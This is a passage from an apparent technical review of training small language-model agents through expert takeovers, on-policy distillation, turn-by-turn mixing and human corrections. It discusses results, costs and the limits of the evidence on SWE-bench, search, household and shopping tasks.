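Training on repetitive runs did similar damage. Small models sometimes read file after file without making progress, and a run full of nearly identical actions has a large effect on training. The filter for repetitive runs removed only 3.6% of the runs in the 32B experiment, but the score was 3.6 points lower without it. At 7B, on a smaller set of bugs, removing the filter lowered the score from 17% to 11%.

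### An early or a late takeover?

To test when the expert should step in, Lauffer and colleagues grouped their takeover runs by the step at which the expert took over, then took 372 runs from each group. They added 372 full expert runs to each set and trained a separate 32B learner on each combined set.

| Switch step | Problems solved | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 155 | 31.0% |
| 7 to 15 | 162 | 32.4% |
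| 16 to 30 | 163 | 32.6% |

The conclusion that later switching helps more rests on a difference of eight problems (1.6 points), which is too small to support it. The standard error is about 15 problems if the results are independent, so the data are compatible with anything from a 4-point disadvantage for later switching to a 7-point advantage. Detecting a true difference of 1.6 points would take nearly 7,000 problems.

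All three scores are also close to the 31.2% that the learner reached before this training, so the test was unlikely to show which takeovers work best. The groups also differ in more than timing. The late group includes only bugs that the learner was still working on after 16 steps, and the expert had less of each run left to complete. These results give no reason to prefer late takeovers.

### On-policy distillation and weak learners

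Distillation trains a smaller model, the learner, on the output of a stronger one, the expert. If the expert writes complete runs and the learner copies them, distillation is behaviour cloning. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes the run and the expert never acts. At each token, which is a word or part of a word, the expert reads the learner's text so far and computes the probability of each possible next token.

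Let $p_t(v)$ be the learner's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, and $q_t(v)$ the expert's. Over a run of $L$ tokens, the learner trains to reduce

$$\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}.$$

Suppose the next word in the expense claim can only be "training" or "travel". If the learner gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the expert 0.1 and 0.9, this position adds 1.03 to the sum. If the learner's probabilities change to 0.3 and 0.7 after training, the position adds only 0.15.

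The learner therefore gets feedback on every word, in situations it reaches through its own actions. But the method needs the expert's probabilities, which most commercial services don't provide and a human expert can't supply. It is also slow when the learner starts out weak. If an agent opens the wrong file at step 2 and doesn't recover for 30 steps, the expert spends most of its effort rating steps that follow from that mistake.

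One remedy is to let the expert take over when the two models disagree too much. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DTDD*, divide the learner's text into segments and measure the average disagreement in each segment $W_j$:

$$d_j=\frac{1}{|W_j|}\sum_{t\in W_j}\sum_{v}\bar p_t(v)\,\big|\log p_t(v)-\log q_t(v)\big|.$$

The inner sum covers only the learner's most probable tokens, and $\bar p_t$ rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. In mathematics problems, the program finds the first segment above a threshold, and the expert writes the rest from the start of that segment. The learner trains on its own part by on-policy distillation and on the expert's part by behaviour cloning.

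Starting from a model with no preparatory training, this method reached 21.3% accuracy on mathematics problems after about 70 updates, while plain distillation took about 180. Both ended near 22%, so in this experiment the weak start slowed training but hardly affected final accuracy.

For language-model agents, the takeovers raised the best score by 4.8 percentage points on household tasks in a text-based world and by 4.1 points on programming. These figures compare each method's best checkpoint, so they may overstate how well both methods perform. Of 23 versions of the experiment, 19 fitted the same pattern. Takeovers tended to help when the expert was clearly better than a learner trained by distillation, could recover from the states the learner reached, and did so in a way the learner could copy. They also had to be neither too rare nor too frequent.

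### Mixing the two models turn by turn

In their work on DAgger for software agents, Li and colleagues compensate for weak learners by having the expert perform part of the early runs. They tested two ways of sharing control. In the first, a random draw at each turn decides whether the expert or the learner acts, as is usual in DAgger, and the expert's share shrinks as training proceeds. In the second, the learner starts each run and the expert finishes it, as in AggreVaTe, and the learner's part grows over time. The expert labels every turn in both versions, as in ordinary DAgger, so the second combines relabelling with a takeover, whereas Lauffer and colleagues use only the takeover.

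The expert was a coding model with 30 billion parameters, and the learners had 4 and 8 billion. The figures below are for 466 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, because the other 34 wouldn't run on the test system.

| Training method | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning on full expert runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
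| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn mixing scored highest at both model sizes. It beat behaviour cloning by 4.4 points at 4B (about 1.5 standard errors) and by 6.4 points at 8B (about 2.2 standard errors). It beat the version in which the expert finishes by only about one standard error at each size. The poor result for reinforcement learning is weak evidence about that method, because it trained on 293 tasks while the others had 2,338 available.

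Much of the initial gain may come from learning to submit an answer. The untrained 4B model submitted a patch for only 52.1% of the problems, but after any of the four kinds of training with an expert, it submitted one for more than 97%. The methods differ mainly in how many of those patches work.

The weak-start problem showed up early in training. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4B learner solved 20 of 100 test problems with either way of sharing control, compared with 13 under on-policy distillation. By the end of training, the distilled learner had nearly caught up with the learner trained using the version in which the expert finishes.

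Li and colleagues also measured the gap between the 4B learner's probabilities and the expert's in the learner's own runs, using the same kind of average as in the distillation formula. Under behaviour cloning, the gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 with more training. It stayed near 0.10 under both ways of sharing control. Further training on full expert runs therefore made the learner less like the expert in the states the learner reached itself.

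Random switching hampered human drivers, but it doesn't hamper a language model, because the model receives the history again at every turn. However, querying the expert at every step takes more computation because, according to Lauffer, the expert must reprocess the context each time.

### A few expert turns may be enough

Model services usually charge less for text they have just processed. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* therefore calculates the price of an expert's work as

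$$C=p_{\text{in}}(N_{\text{in}}-N_{\text{cache}})+p_{\text{cache}}N_{\text{cache}}+p_{\text{out}}N_{\text{out}},$$

where $N_{\text{in}}$ counts the tokens the expert reads, $N_{\text{cache}}$ those among them that the service has stored from the previous call, and $N_{\text{out}}$ those it writes. The three values of $p$ are prices per token. Typically, reading a stored token costs a tenth as much as reading a new one, and writing a token costs four to five times as much.

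Suppose an expert takes over after 30,000 tokens of history. At each turn it writes 500 tokens, and the software returns 500 more. If new input costs 1 unit per token and output costs 5, the first turn costs 32,500 units, mostly for reading the history. Each of the next four costs about 6,600, so a five-turn takeover averages about 11,800 units per turn, compared with 32,500 for a one-turn takeover. Longer takeovers are cheaper per turn, but more of their states result from the expert's actions.

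The study compared takeovers with further full demonstrations on three tasks: answering questions by searching Wikipedia, household tasks in a text-based world, and programming on a command line. Short takeovers outperformed the best result from full demonstrations on the search and programming tasks, with 20% and 83% lower expert cost, respectively. On the household tasks, five-turn takeovers used 22% less expert text than takeovers that ran to the end, with only slightly lower accuracy.

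In the search task, the benefit levelled off after two or three expert turns. In the household tasks, agents learned more from five expert turns than from one. These results are the best evidence so far, and they suggest that most of the benefit comes from the first steps of a takeover, although a single step can be too short to show a complete recovery.

On the search task, calling the expert only for runs in which the learner had failed gave about the same accuracy as calling it for all runs, at 30% lower cost. This requires knowing which runs failed. On the household tasks, on-policy distillation performed worse than short takeovers throughout, although it used 9.9 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 0.67 hours for the takeovers.

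### When the expert gets lost too

A stronger model may not be able to rescue a run that has gone badly wrong. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) had expert models complete mathematics solutions that a learner had begun. When the learner's solution was heading for a wrong answer, the expert succeeded much less often if it took over later. The learner needs help with those later states, so a project has to choose between having the expert start there and having it start earlier, when its answers are more reliable.

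Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, call this the "prefix trap". Their method uses recorded expert runs instead of the learner's histories. It stops a run at some step and has the learner propose the next action, which the expert then rates. The software never carries out that action, so an error can't lead to further errors. The method also uses early steps more often than late ones, because the learner and the expert have had less time to diverge.

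Using states from the expert's runs gave better results than ordinary on-policy distillation on mathematics problems with a large gap between expert and learner. The two methods did about equally well on search tasks, where the expert's ratings were already reliable. Using the expert's states was also at least four times faster per run. These states can therefore be the better choice when the expert can't give good answers in the states the learner reaches.

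A more capable expert isn't always a better teacher. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable of four expert models was the least effective teacher. The paper attributes this to a mismatch with the learner. The expert's ratings have to separate the learner's good attempts from its bad ones, but a very capable model's ratings may simply reflect a different way of working.

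Results can also change completely from one task to another. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, trained small models for customer service and for shopping on a simulated website. They compared training on full expert runs with training on corrections of individual actions in the learner's runs. In a third version, the expert also wrote a short critique explaining each mistake, and the learner trained to produce both the critique and the correct action.

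| Task and learner | No training | Full expert runs | Corrected actions | Critiques and corrected actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, Gemma E2B | 24.5% | 50.4% | 35.9% | 46.6% |
| Customer service, Gemma E4B | 42.4% | 53.8% | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| Customer service, Nemotron 4B | 47.8% | 53.3% | 52.1% | 60.3% |
| Shopping, Gemma E2B | 43.1% | 19.1% | 54.6% | 65.3% |
| Shopping, Gemma E4B | 42.1% | 16.4% | 59.2% | 62.6% |
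| Shopping, Nemotron 4B | 24.3% | 15.0% | 31.6% | 58.9% |

Training on corrected actions alone worked less well than training on full expert runs in customer service, but much better in shopping. The shopping result reflects an unusual failure in which learners trained on full runs kept searching for products until they ran out of turns, and did worse than with no training at all. They had learned to search like the expert but had not learned when to stop. The expert completed only 53.1% of the shopping tasks. It could see the reference solution and the marking criteria when it made corrections, so the methods differed in more than their starting states.

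Mixing full runs with critique data is a sensible default, but it isn't always best. In customer service, an equal mixture gave the best results for the two Gemma learners, 53.7% and 60.1%. For the Nemotron learner, the mixture reached 56.0%, while critique data alone reached 60.3%.

### People who correct software agents

A limited search found no study that compares human takeovers of web, computer-use or coding agents with full human demonstrations at equal cost. Such comparisons exist for robots. For example, *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) matched the number of recorded episodes and found that an operator's corrections led to higher success than extra demonstrations. The available work on software agents describes how or when people give corrections, but doesn't test whether corrections train agents better than full demonstrations.

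The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system ByteDance built to collect human corrections while its computer-use agent works. At every step, the agent proposes next actions and gives its reasoning, and a person either accepts a proposal or writes a better thought and action. The software carries out each choice immediately, so the person sees the result. ByteDance regularly replaces the agent with its latest version so that people correct the mistakes it currently makes. The report's experiments test the finished agent, which was also trained on other data and with reinforcement learning, so they don't isolate the effect of the corrections.

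For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people supervising a web agent in 400 runs. Each person supervised ten set tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten of their own choice. They took over when the agent made an error or got stuck, but also when it struggled with a complicated page or ignored a preference they hadn't mentioned, so a takeover doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. Someone who asks for toothpaste and then rejects the brand the agent picked is adding a new instruction. An agent trained to copy that correction might learn to prefer the new brand for everyone.

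The participants also differed in how they intervened. Some rarely did, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, and others made short corrections and gave control back. Guo and colleagues used the recordings to train models that predict when a person will step in, rather than to teach the agent better actions.

### What a human expert would change

The recordings by Guo and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much of a person's time each human step takes. On the set tasks, people took an average of 1.6 steps per run in 23.9 seconds, or about 15 seconds per step. The agent worked for another 93.1 seconds, so if the person watched throughout, each human step took about 73 seconds of their time, roughly five times as much.

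At 15 seconds per step, a person could do all 8.7 steps of an average run in about 130 seconds and record almost nine human actions, compared with 1.6 from watching and correcting an agent for 117 seconds. This estimate assumes that the steps people took over were no harder than the rest and that people had nothing else to do while the agent worked. If the agent could call for help reliably, the time spent per human step would be much closer to 15 seconds.

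These runs were short, so they provide little evidence of how much effort it takes to understand a long history. A history of 30,000 tokens is roughly 22,000 English words and would take about 90 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. No one would read it all. The clerk in the expense claim example would look at the half-finished form and perhaps the last few steps, and might miss the agent's mistaken note about conference hotels.

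Once a human expert has understood the situation, it may be worth keeping them in control for several steps, as with a model. If a clerk needs five minutes to catch up and 15 seconds for each action, a one-step correction takes 315 seconds. A five-step takeover takes 75 seconds per action, and a 15-step takeover takes 35. The best takeover length for a model may not suit a person, because the two need different amounts of time to read and act.

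Recordings of human work also lack the reasoning that these agents write before they act and learn from. They show only clicks and typing, so an agent trained directly on them might learn to act without reasoning. ByteDance first asked people to add their reasons afterwards, but they could rarely reconstruct what they had been thinking. It then had them speak their thoughts aloud as they worked, and a language model turned the transcripts into readable text. *UI-Mate* (2026) instead has a model write the missing reasoning without changing the person's actions. Automatic checks reject text that doesn't match the action or that reveals information the agent wouldn't have had. Text that passes these checks may still not give the person's actual reason.

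A human expert may also know things that are not in the agent's history. Suppose the clerk remembers a phone call in which a manager agreed to pay for one hotel from the training budget. If the clerk enters the hotel under that budget, an agent that sees only the form and the rules learns to make the mistake it should avoid. Zeng and colleagues found that giving an expert model access to hidden task information made its critiques more useful, raising the learner's success rate by an average of 7.5 points. The clerk's knowledge can help in the same way only if it also reaches the agent, for example through a note on the claim that records the manager's approval.
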